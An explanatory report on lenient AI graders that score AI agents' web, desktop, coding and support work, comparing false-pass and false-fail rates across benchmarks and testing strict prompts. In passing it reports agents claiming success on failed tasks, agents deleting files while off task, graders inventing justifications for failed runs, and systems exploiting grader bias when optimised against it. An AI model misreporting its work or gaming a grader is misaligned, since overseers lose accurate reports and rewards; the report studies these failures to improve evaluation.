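# Leniency in AI Graders of Agent Work, and How to Validate Them

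## What an AI grader does and what counts as leniency

An AI grader is a language model that reads a piece of work and gives it a verdict or a score. Other names for it include judge, verifier, validator and autograder. Developers now use AI graders to assess the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as browsing, running code or editing files. They use the verdicts and scores to calculate benchmark results, choose training data and set the rewards from which new agents learn. A grader is lenient if it systematically gives work higher marks than it deserves, usually compared with the marks human experts would give.

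*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose task was to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The agent did the task badly, but the grader produced reasoning to justify the run and approved it. In a similar task from the same paper, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for the product, added the first result to the cart without filtering the results or sorting them by price, and never checked out. The grader wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant and marked the run a success.

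In a third run, the target was the least expensive red blanket. A grader with more detailed instructions noted in its written reasoning that the agent had compared no prices, but still passed the run because a red blanket was in the cart. So a grader can identify the decisive fact and still give the wrong verdict.

### Why models grade agents at all

A script could check the cart, but someone would first have to decide how opaque a case must be, and whether an agent that picks the cheapest case by luck has done what the user wanted. People can often recognise a good result without being able to write a rule for it.

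Hand-written checks also make mistakes. VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks, comes with scripts that inspect the final state of the site. Andrade and colleagues found that these scripts accepted only 58% of the runs that people had judged successful. Fixing string-matching bugs, wrong annotations and unstated requirements raised the figure to 92%. A script also needs an environment to inspect, and Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that a stored recording of a run no longer has a live one.

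Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but warns that they reject valid solutions their writers did not foresee. In one flight-booking test, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the test recorded a failure.

Human experts grade such cases well but slowly. For Sun and colleagues, three annotators read every screenshot, thought and action of each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Grading 1,019 runs took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) spent about 500 person-hours on 2,458 yes-or-no labels, each for a single requirement. Their records of coding agents average 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly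 the length of a short novel. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate grader that Sun and colleagues tested, could grade all 1,019 runs for about $100. Human grading costs so much more that runs often go ungraded unless a model grades them.

### From rubric to verdict

An AI grader receives the task, a rubric and the agent's trajectory. The rubric is a written list of criteria the work must meet, often with points for each. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's run, with its actions, tool outputs, screenshots and final answer.

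*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a grader for web tasks that they built at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase. The verifier is a good example because it has all the usual stages. First, a model writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing the trajectory, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did. The criteria should not overlap, because otherwise the agent loses points several times for one early mistake.

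The grader then selects the evidence. A long run may contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant to any given criterion. The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot's relevance to every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each. Other graders select more crudely. In Sun and colleagues' standard set-up, the grader gets the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

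With the evidence in hand, the grader gives a verdict on each criterion, either yes or no or a number of points. Rosset and colleagues add the points up as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

where A is the set of criteria that apply. The restriction matters for tasks such as "buy organic blueberries, or non-organic ones if there are none": only one of the two criteria can count, and the other drops out of both sums.

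An invented rubric for the phone case task could give three points for choosing an opaque case, four for establishing that it is the cheapest, and three for adding it to the cart. An agent that adds the first opaque case it finds earns 6 out of 10. Anthropic distinguishes weighted scoring, where the total has to reach a threshold, from binary scoring, where every check has to succeed. This run passes under weighted scoring with a threshold of 0.6 but fails under binary scoring. If a lenient grader also awards the four points for price, the run passes under either rule.

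Many graders use no rubric and give a single verdict on the whole run, as all 27 models in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues did. This is simpler, but a single score can easily hide a critical error. Separate criteria at least show where the grader gave points, although the grader can still be wrong. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent for a secret key. The agent correctly refuses, but its refusal reveals a hidden instruction. The criterion is whether the agent kept its hidden instructions out of its messages. The grader answers yes because the agent refused to reveal secrets, which was good but irrelevant to this criterion.

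Graders also differ in what they judge. Outcome grading measures whether the agent achieved the user's goal, while process grading measures how well it worked. Suppose an agent finds the right product but can't go further because the site requires a password it doesn't have. Rosset and colleagues give this run full marks for process but a fail for outcome, because the user's cart is still empty. An agent can also reach a correct answer through a faulty process. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or checked through the environment, even if it was correct. The agent's closing message isn't enough to judge either outcome or process. Anthropic defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer.

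A grader that passes the login-wall run is therefore lenient if it is meant to judge the outcome, but correct if it is meant to judge the process. Some disputes over leniency may only be disagreements about which of the two the grader should judge, and nobody can call a grader lenient until that is settled.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct. These labels usually come from experts and sometimes from scripts. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with the following reference labels and grader verdicts (the numbers are invented).

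| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Failed runs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All runs | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The base rate, the true share of successful work, is 50%. The 20 failed runs that the grader passes are false passes, and the false-pass rate is their share of all failed runs, 20 out of 50 or 40%. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the typical false pass as a fluent but failed run that the grader scores as a success. The failure-detection rate is the other side of the same number: the grader catches 30 failures out of 50, or 60%. The 5 successful runs that it rejects are false fails, which makes the false-fail rate 10%. (Papers usually write false positive rate, true negative rate and false negative rate for these three.)

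This grader is right on 75 of 100 runs, but telling whether it is too lenient or too strict requires both error rates. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed work, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, are fairer summaries than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other, but they don't show the direction of the errors either.

The agent's reported score does not reliably show how lenient the grader is. Here the score is 65% and the true success rate is 50%, so the leniency is visible. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, grades a weaker agent that succeeds on 20 of 100 runs, it passes 18 of the successes and 32 of the 80 failures. It reports a success rate of 50%, and nearly two thirds of its passes are wrong. For a strong agent that succeeds on 80 runs, it passes 72 successes and 8 failures and reports 80%,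 which is exactly correct. The grader is equally lenient in all three cases, but in the last one the 8 false passes offset the 8 false fails.

### Errors that resemble leniency

A grader can give an agent too high a score without being lenient. If it misgrades 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed runs, it would report a 32% success rate for an agent whose true rate is 20%, because there are more failures than successes to misgrade.

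Leniency is different from inconsistency. When Sun and colleagues reran the same grader on the same input, with some randomness in how it generated text, between 6% and 9% of its verdicts flipped. Repeated grading averages out that kind of error. Peng and colleagues found that letting a grader vote several times improved its verdicts, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes, but that further votes could not correct mistakes it made every time. Leniency mostly consists of these repeated mistakes. In Andrade and colleagues' web tasks, majority voting raised one grader's failure-detection rate from 47% to 48%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) points out that a system optimising against the grader's scores can exploit this error because it has a consistent direction.

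Leniency is also distinct from self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Self-preference can raise marks too, but only for some work. The leniency that Andrade and colleagues measured also appeared when the grader and agent came from different model families, and when the grader saw screenshots and descriptions of actions but none of the agent's own prose. Choosing a grader from another company therefore remedies self-preference but, on this evidence, not leniency.

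Sometimes the rubric or the script is at fault. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent had to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes. It bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest, and the benchmark's script accepted the purchase. A grader that passes this run agrees with the reference label, so its pass isn't counted as a false pass. A stricter grader failed the run because the agent hadn't checked the price, and this was recorded as a false fail. Measured leniency is relative to the reference labels, so a careful grader will look too strict if those labels require too little.

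Graders can also be too strict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a grader that failed an agent because the agent's explanation lacked a particular stock phrase. Most of the graders that Sun and colleagues compared lean lenient, but a smaller group, including GPT-5.2, catches more failures and also rejects more good work. The best few are close to balanced. A model's strictness can also vary with the kind of work. Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, and more permissive on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Testing a grader for leniency on one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about its leniency on another.

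### From trivia answers to agent runs

The use of language models as graders spread from 2023. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) traces it to G-Eval, which showed that GPT-based graders with structured prompts could agree with human judgements, and to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which showed the same for open-ended conversation. The MT-Bench work already listed several biases, including graders' preference for longer answers and for their own. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) reported leniency even on a very easy task, grading short answers to 400 trivia questions with the correct answers supplied. They modelled each grader as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise guessing, then estimated how often a guess marked the answer correct. An unbiased guesser would do so half the time. The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 and 90% for the 70-billion-parameter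 Llama 3. It was above half for seven of the eight graders in their table, and 19% for the other, a small model called JudgeLM.

The best graders in that study still made more false fails than false passes, which can happen even if a grader leans lenient, as long as most of the answers it grades are correct. These graders were much older models than the ones now in use, and their task was to compare a line of text with a list of accepted answers. Agent runs gave graders a far longer record to read, and that record can be wrong about what happened. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes the response to these problems, which is to use graders that are themselves agents and can check what happened.

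## How often AI graders pass failed agent work

Published false-pass rates for AI graders of agent work range from about 1% to 74%. Weak grading models account for some of the high rates, but the same model's performance can also vary widely between settings. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, graders running on GPT-5.2 passed 1% to 28% of failed web runs, depending on the tasks and on the procedure built around the model.

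### Agreement bias on web and desktop tasks

The most detailed measurements come from Andrade and colleagues at Georgia Tech, who call the tendency to approve flawed runs "agreement bias". They collected about 1,300 runs from two agents. The first, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the shopping, classified-ad and forum tasks of VisualWebArena and succeeded on 47% of them. The second, UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, did the desktop tasks of the OSWorld benchmark and succeeded on 22%. Each grader received the whole run as a sequence of screenshots and actions and rated it a success, partial success or failure. Only "success" counted as a pass.

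The paper speaks of 13 or more model families, although the 14 graders in its main comparison come from just four developers. All 14 leaned lenient. These are six of them, with error rates in per cent:

| Grader | False passes, web | False fails, web | False passes, desktop | False fails, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 9 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 69 | 6 | 51 | 1 |
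| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 15 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 10 | 37 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 12 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 29 | 17 | 14 | 10 |

With both sets of tasks pooled, the graders detected between 34% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 78% (GPT-5) of the agents' failures. The lowest detection rate on web tasks alone was 26%. The paper's introduction understates the problem by giving rates "as low as 50%". The graders overstated the agents' pooled success rate by 8 to 41 percentage points.

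Benchmark scripts supplied the reference labels, with the VisualWebArena corrections described earlier. When checked against human labels, the corrected scripts accepted no failures but rejected 8% of successes. If they do the same here, about 8% of the web runs labelled as failures were really successes. That is far too small a share to explain a false-pass rate of 53%, though it could explain a noticeable part of GPT-5's 29%.

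The evidence on robots is much thinner. Andrade and colleagues had a grader supervise a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. In this test they measured how often the arm finished, not how often the grader detected failures. The arm finished 24% of 50 attempts on its own and 16% with an ordinary grader, a difference of four attempts.

### Scales, reasoning and stronger agents

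Andrade and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader with and without a "partial success" option. Without it, failure detection fell from 47% to 36% on web tasks, but only from 63% to 61% on desktop tasks. The option lets the grader mark a doubtful run as a partial success, which counts as a fail, instead of passing it. Scales with more than three steps brought no meaningful further gain.

They also tried 28 scoring templates, including numeric scores, true-or-false statements and lettered options. In some, they reworded the labels or shuffled their order, which are standard remedies for other grader biases. The verdicts clustered at the favourable end with every template, and the grader rarely chose "uncertain" when that was an option. When the grader had to give a confidence score from 1 to 10, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half of the runs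 had succeeded.

Extra reasoning helped the grader detect failures more than the paper's summary suggests. On web tasks, failure detection rose from 44% with no written reasoning to 47% with step-by-step reasoning and 55% with the model's extended reasoning mode. On desktop tasks, it rose from 60% to 63% and then 73%. The summary calls the bias resilient to additional computation at grading time, which is fair for majority voting. Even with extended reasoning, the grader still passed 45% of failed web runs, which is too many to rely on it.

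Two other additions had less effect. Giving the grader a web search tool slightly lowered failure detection, to 44%. Giving it evaluation rubrics written for the benchmark raised detection to 53% but also raised false fails from 10% to 17%. A two-step method that makes the model describe good performance before it sees the run detected 71% of failures.

The share of failures a grader catches also depends on the agent. On the same web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of two weaker agents, which succeeded on about a third of the tasks, but 47% of the failures of a stronger agent. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 42% of a weak agent's failures and 28% of the stronger agent's. The stronger agent was also a Gemini model, so its relation to the graders could contribute to the gap, but other data with other graders show the same pattern.

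On desktop tasks, three AI graders detected failures more often in longer runs, averaging 41% for runs of up to 10 steps and 89% for runs of more than 30. Only 2% of those long runs had succeeded, and many of the agents had visibly gone off task, for example by deleting files or repeatedly opening irrelevant applications. The higher detection rate therefore reflects these obvious failures more than the length of the runs. It is weak evidence of how well graders would catch a single mistake by a capable agent in a hundred-step run.

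### Two older web graders with a newer model inside

Rosset and colleagues tested two widely used graders for web agents. WebVoyager's grader, originally built on GPT-4V, receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of the agent's actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, picks out the most relevant screenshots and reads the full list of actions. It ignores the agent's final answer, which the agent might have invented.

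The test set, CUAVerifierBench, has two parts. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people on each run. Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's grader on GPT-4o and WebJudge on o4-mini, then reran both on GPT-5.2. The table gives their error rates in per cent, judged by outcome.

| Grader and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs |
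|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |

The 60% figure understates the problem, because the accuracy and error rates together imply that only about one in six of those 106 runs succeeded. On GPT-4o, WebVoyager's grader would then report a success rate of roughly 65%, and more than three quarters of its passes would be wrong.

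Both graders had scored higher in earlier tests. WebVoyager reported that its grader, running on GPT-4V, had 85% agreement with human verdicts on 300 tasks. Here, running on GPT-4o, it was 67% accurate on the larger part and 48% on the smaller. WebJudge fell from about 86% agreement in its own validation to 72% and 64% here. Agreement measured on one agent and set of tasks evidently does not carry over to others.

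Switching the graders to GPT-5.2 sharply reduced false passes, but on the first part much of the change traded false passes for false failures. WebJudge with GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the successful runs there, and its kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. The kappa of WebVoyager's grader rose from 0.31 to 0.43 on the first part and from 0.13 to 0.36 on the second. The Universal Verifier, running on the same model, had false-pass rates of 1% and 8%, so the rate also depends a good deal on the procedure around the model.

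All 246 runs came from one agent, Fara-7B, a small model whose failures may be unusually easy or hard to spot. Rosset and colleagues partly addressed this with a larger comparison that included an agent built on GPT-5 and used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the reference instead of human labels. By that reference, the graders supplied with three web benchmarks passed 60%, 23% and 25% of Fara-7B's failures, and 72%, 49% and 49% of the GPT-5 agent's. An AI reference is a weaker standard than an expert one, but the graders passed more of the stronger agent's failures, as in the Georgia Tech result, and here the grader and the stronger agent were not both Gemini models.

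### AgentRewardBench and the 70% ceiling

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI graders of web agents against labels from six experts. The 1,302 runs came from agents built on four models, on tasks from five benchmarks that ranged from online shopping to office software. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89% of the time. The main measure was precision, the share of a grader's passes that are correct. The best grader, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed were failures by the experts' labels.

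It is easy to read this as a false-pass rate of 30%, but precision depends on the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,s}{t\,s + f\,(1-s)}$$

Here s is the base rate, t is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and f is the false-pass rate. The best grader passed 83% of successful runs. If a quarter of all runs succeeded, a precision of 70% corresponds to a false-pass rate of only about 12%, because with three failures for every success, even a modest error rate produces many wrong passes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, reports similar false-pass rates for one GPT-4o grader, which passed 4.7% to 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent.

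These rates are far below the ones from Georgia Tech, although the graders are older. Andrade and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the runs. The agents in AgentRewardBench were weaker, and some failed by looping endlessly or hitting "page not found" errors, which are easy for a grader to spot. Andrade and colleagues' own ordinary grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 73% precision on the VisualWebArena part of AgentRewardBench. It passed 53% of the failed runs in their harder collection, where its precision works out to about 60%.

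Newer graders have exceeded the 70% ceiling, at least on that part of the benchmark. The best of the original 12 reached 65% there. An ordinary grader on o4-mini reached 80%, and adding the two-step method raised that to 86%, slightly above the benchmark's own uncorrected scripts.

The expert annotators may also have been too lenient. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the annotators had marked as successful and, using their own guidelines, judged 8 to be failures. A grader that passed those 8 runs got credit for a correct verdict, so the published precision could be too high. It is hard to say by how much, because the sample is small and the two teams defined success differently.

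The errors were large enough to change comparisons between agents. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, the experts found that the Qwen2.5-VL agent succeeded on 33% of tasks and the GPT-4o agent on 42%. A GPT-4o grader gave them success rates of 53% and 50%, which reversed their order. But on WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks, the grader gave two of the four agents lower success rates than the experts did.

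*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also tested whether stronger agents produce more convincing failures. Within the same tasks, false passes rose with the agent's success rate for all 15 evaluators (14 of them based on language models), with an average rank correlation of 0.80. There were only four agents, and every evaluator read the same runs, so the evaluators' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the results fit the two comparisons above, and this time most of the graders were unrelated to the strongest agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

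The language-model graders also passed a larger share of failed runs on tasks that at least one other agent had solved (23–26%) than on tasks that no other agent had solved (12.4%). One plausible reason is that an agent that fails a feasible task often completes most of it, so the failed run looks much like a success.

### Newer models

Most of the graders described so far run on models from 2024 and 2025. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues compared 27 graders, including some that run on newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The graders judged web, mobile, Ubuntu and Windows runs, 57% of which were failures. They accepted false successes, in which the agent declares the task finished but has failed, far more often than they rejected good work.

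On a harder subset of 284 runs, the best grader's accuracy fell below 70% and the average was 52%, close to chance. The human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these runs, so they are difficult for people too. The subset shows how graders handle borderline cases, but it would greatly underestimate their accuracy on ordinary ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also examines false successes, using 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, and 1,879 from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps. Agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs on tau2-bench's telecom tasks, but in 45–48% of failed runs in some of its other domains. AI graders were poor at finding these runs. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best grader did. These classifiers have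 to learn from labelled runs, which a new task does not have, but their results show that the records contained usable signs of failure that the graders missed.

Graders have also been compared directly with one another in customer service. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models as support agents through 500 scenarios based on real calls. Five graders scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on following the workflow, using tools correctly, obeying the company's restrictions, communicating well and resolving the case efficiently. A fixed rule then turned the scores into a pass or fail. A pass required at least 4 for both workflow and restrictions and no invented actions, among other conditions.

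One grader, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on all five dimensions. Its average for workflow was 3.03, compared with 2.33 to 2.72 for the others. It also gave the highest or joint-highest pass rate to 16 of the 17 agents, while GPT-5.5 gave the lowest or joint-lowest to 16. Using the same rubric on the same conversations, GPT-5.5 passed the agent built on GPT-5.4 in 33.8% of scenarios, and Gemma-4-31B passed it in 58.6%. All five graders still ranked that agent first.

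Laskar and colleagues describe the Gemma pattern as a general leniency bias, but note that without human labels nobody can tell which grader is accurate. GPT-5.5 might be too strict. Gemma-4-31B also played the customer in every conversation, and it is unknown whether that made it more generous. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of grader alone can change a reported success rate by 25 points.

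### Graders that pass almost no failed work

Some graders are too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter grader that checked runs step by step flagged every faultless run as faulty. A grader that looked only at outcomes flagged a third of them, and a 14-billion-parameter model that checked step by step flagged none. Strictness can therefore come from a weak model too, and is then no more informative than leniency.

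Graders can also be strict and mostly right. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a grader to look for procedural violations in customer-service runs, including runs the benchmark had accepted. When runs with violations no longer counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Manual checks confirmed 89% of 150 randomly sampled assessments by the grader. A separate check of all 131 runs flagged as successful but improper put the grader's precision at 92–95%, so the violations it reported were usually real. That check did not measure how many violations the grader missed, which is the error a lenient grader makes.

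The best evidence for an accurate grader comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*. They built a system that generates tasks in 16 desktop applications, such as Blender and LibreOffice, for agents that can use both the graphical interface and a command line. GPT-5.4 scores each run from 0 to 1, and runs that score at least 0.75 become training data. To check the grader, three annotators labelled a sample of 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs from each application without knowing the scores.

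| Human verdict | Accepted by the grader | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 475 | 25 |
| Partial success | 5 | 406 |
| Failure | 0 | 49 |
| Total | 480 | 480 |

If anything short of full success counts as failure, the grader passed 5 of 460 failed runs, or about 1%, and failed 25 of 500 full successes, or 5%. These rates come from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs. When Shi and colleagues weighted the results by each application's true acceptance rate, the grader agreed with the annotators 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. An audit of this size could miss a rare kind of false pass, but not a false-pass rate close to GPT-5's 29% on web tasks.

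This grader differs from others in several ways, and the most likely to matter is the evidence it uses. Under its instructions, command output and the exported file are authoritative for tasks that produce a file, and the final screenshot is the main evidence for other tasks. A grader of web shopping usually has to infer from screenshots whether the agent compared prices, because no file records this.

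The 0.75 cut-off probably also helps, because it lets the grader give partial credit without passing the work, and nearly all the unsuccessful work in the sample was partly done. But a graded scale is not enough by itself. Andrade and colleagues also counted partial success as a fail, and their graders still passed large shares of failed runs.

The tasks were also cleaner. Before using a task, Shi and colleagues had an AI reviewer open the application, check that the instruction was feasible and unambiguous, and rewrite or discard it if it wasn't. That leaves less room for disputes over questions like whether a phone case is opaque enough.

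GPT-5.4 is newer than most of the models above, but graders that use recent models can still be lenient. WebVoyager's grader passed 28% of failures on the smaller set when it used GPT-5.2. Shi and colleagues audited one grader in one configuration, so the effects of the model, evidence, cut-off and tasks can't be separated in their figures. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4's strictness varied with the kind of work, so it may be less accurate than it was on desktop files when the work leaves less to check.

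## What happens when the instructions demand strict grading

The simplest response to a lenient grader is to tell it to be strict. This could raise the grader's threshold, meaning how much evidence it needs before it passes the work, which would reduce false passes but add false fails. It could also help the grader tell good work from bad, which is the only way to reduce both kinds of error.

### RuVerBench

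RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues released in June 2026, is the most direct test on agent work. It contains 2,458 pairs, each with one agent output and one criterion, and the grader decides whether the output meets the criterion. In 1,615 pairs, the output is a research report, and the criteria cover format, numbers, logic and facts. The other 843 use the trajectories of coding agents, with criteria about the requested outcome, planning, tool use and project rules.

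Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and agreed on 90% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They also removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were too vague to label reliably. One criterion, for example, required "the most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Graders would probably do worse on rubrics that still contain such criteria.

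Peng and colleagues tested 18 graders. The table gives the balanced accuracy of seven of them, averaged over the four categories in each domain.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
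| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best graders come close to the human reference, the average score of the two labelling groups. That reference somewhat overstates human performance, because the final labels came from the groups' own answers. On coding, the groups scored 94.8 and 86.2, and GPT-5.4 scored between them.

Peng and colleagues also examined the wrong verdicts of three top graders. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and more permissive on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse pattern, sometimes overlooking missing steps in coding runs but judging facts and formatting in reports strictly. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned permissive on both. These are only tendencies, and the paper doesn't give separate error rates for them. Even on coding, GPT-5.4 passed a run that had merged only some of the repetitive tests it should have merged. The three graders made mostly different mistakes,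 with an average overlap of 16% on research and 21% on coding. An instruction to be strict therefore starts from a different level of strictness in each model, and even in the same model on different kinds of work.

### What the strict prompt changed

The default coding prompt in RuVerBench already ends with an instruction to evaluate "strictly according to the Check description". Peng and colleagues tested adding a stronger instruction to pass a criterion only if the agent had met it explicitly and completely, and to fail it if the evidence was implicit, ambiguous or partial. They also tested a flexible prompt, which told the grader to accept different wording or ordering as long as the meaning was equivalent. The table shows how many points each prompt raised or lowered balanced accuracy.

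| Grader | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Research, strict | Research, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

On coding, the strict prompt helped three graders and hurt three. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, and the two weakest did gain the most. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points, so a badly chosen instruction can also hurt a strong model. On research reports, where the default prompt already included an instruction to reject partial coverage, the strict prompt lowered four of the six graders' scores.

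Balanced accuracy doesn't show the direction of errors, so two graders can gain the same amount in opposite ways. Suppose, in an invented example, that a grader accepts 96% of the criteria agents met and rejects 52% of those they didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 74. A stricter prompt might change those rates to 90% and 82%, raising balanced accuracy to 86. Another grader could start at 60% and 88%, also averaging 74, and reach 86 by becoming more generous and accepting 84% of the met criteria while still rejecting 88% of the unmet ones. Peng and colleagues published only the change in balanced accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B probably caught more failures under the strict prompt, and Kimi K2.6 probably rejected too much good work, but the paper's figures don't establish either.

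A grader's balanced accuracy can rise while it gives more wrong verdicts. In the full coding set, agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, or 83%. If a prompt raises the share of unmet criteria the grader rejects by 20 percentage points and lowers the share of met criteria it accepts by 10, balanced accuracy rises by 5 points. But ordinary accuracy falls by about 5 points, because met criteria far outnumber unmet ones.

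The experiment also used only a fixed 20% of the benchmark, or about 169 coding pairs. If the mix of labels matches the full set, only about 29 of those pairs are unmet criteria, and roughly three of the 29 concern planning. Planning counts for a quarter of the score, so one changed verdict among those three would move the total by about 4 points. Reruns with the same prompt typically varied by about a point or less, so randomness in the graders' output doesn't explain the large changes, but a different sample of criteria might have produced different changes.

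### How a threshold alone changes accuracy

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) varied only the threshold for accepting trivia answers. They asked Qwen3.5-9B whether a smaller model's short answers were correct, without showing it the right answers, and accepted an answer only if the probability it gave to "yes" exceeded the threshold. The first two columns of results are their error rates in per cent, and the last is calculated from them.

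| Cut-off | False passes | False fails | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 | 10 | 78.5 |
| 0.88 | 6 | 25 | 84.5 |
| 0.97 | 2 | 47 | 75.5 |

The grader is equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones in all three rows. It starts out too lenient, so raising the cut-off first improves balanced accuracy. Raising it further reduces balanced accuracy, because the grader then rejects nearly half of the correct answers. The same mechanism could explain much of the RuVerBench result. A strict prompt would help a grader whose default cut-off was too low and hurt one whose cut-off was already about right. This would also explain why both prompts lowered the coding scores of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it doesn't explain why Seed 2.0 Pro improved with both.

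Instructing the grader to be certain had much less effect than changing the cut-off. When Yue and Vance told the same grader to say yes only if the answer was fully correct and it was certain, it accepted 68% of all answers, compared with about 70% before. Its rate of rejecting correct answers rose from 8.9% to 10.4%. Andrade and colleagues had similarly found that leniency on web tasks persisted across 28 scoring templates.

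Wording has a much larger effect when it changes the rule for passing. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) loosened a safety rubric from strict to lenient, the four models tested changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Graders can evidently follow a change in threshold if the rubric spells it out. Whether the new verdicts are more accurate depends on where the correct threshold lies.

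In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton describes using GPT-OSS-120B to grade four models' explanations of their sentiment ratings, including its own. The grader gave generous marks even though its prompt asked it to be "very critical". After Overton added three lines telling it to act as a harsh but fair evaluator, most average scores fell by a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. Its coherence score for its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, a far larger drop than for the other three models. The spread of scores also widened, which Overton takes as a sign of sharper judgement. But without expert labels, the scores can't show whether the harsher grader was more accurate or wrong more often.

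### Strict, rigorous, exacting and lenient

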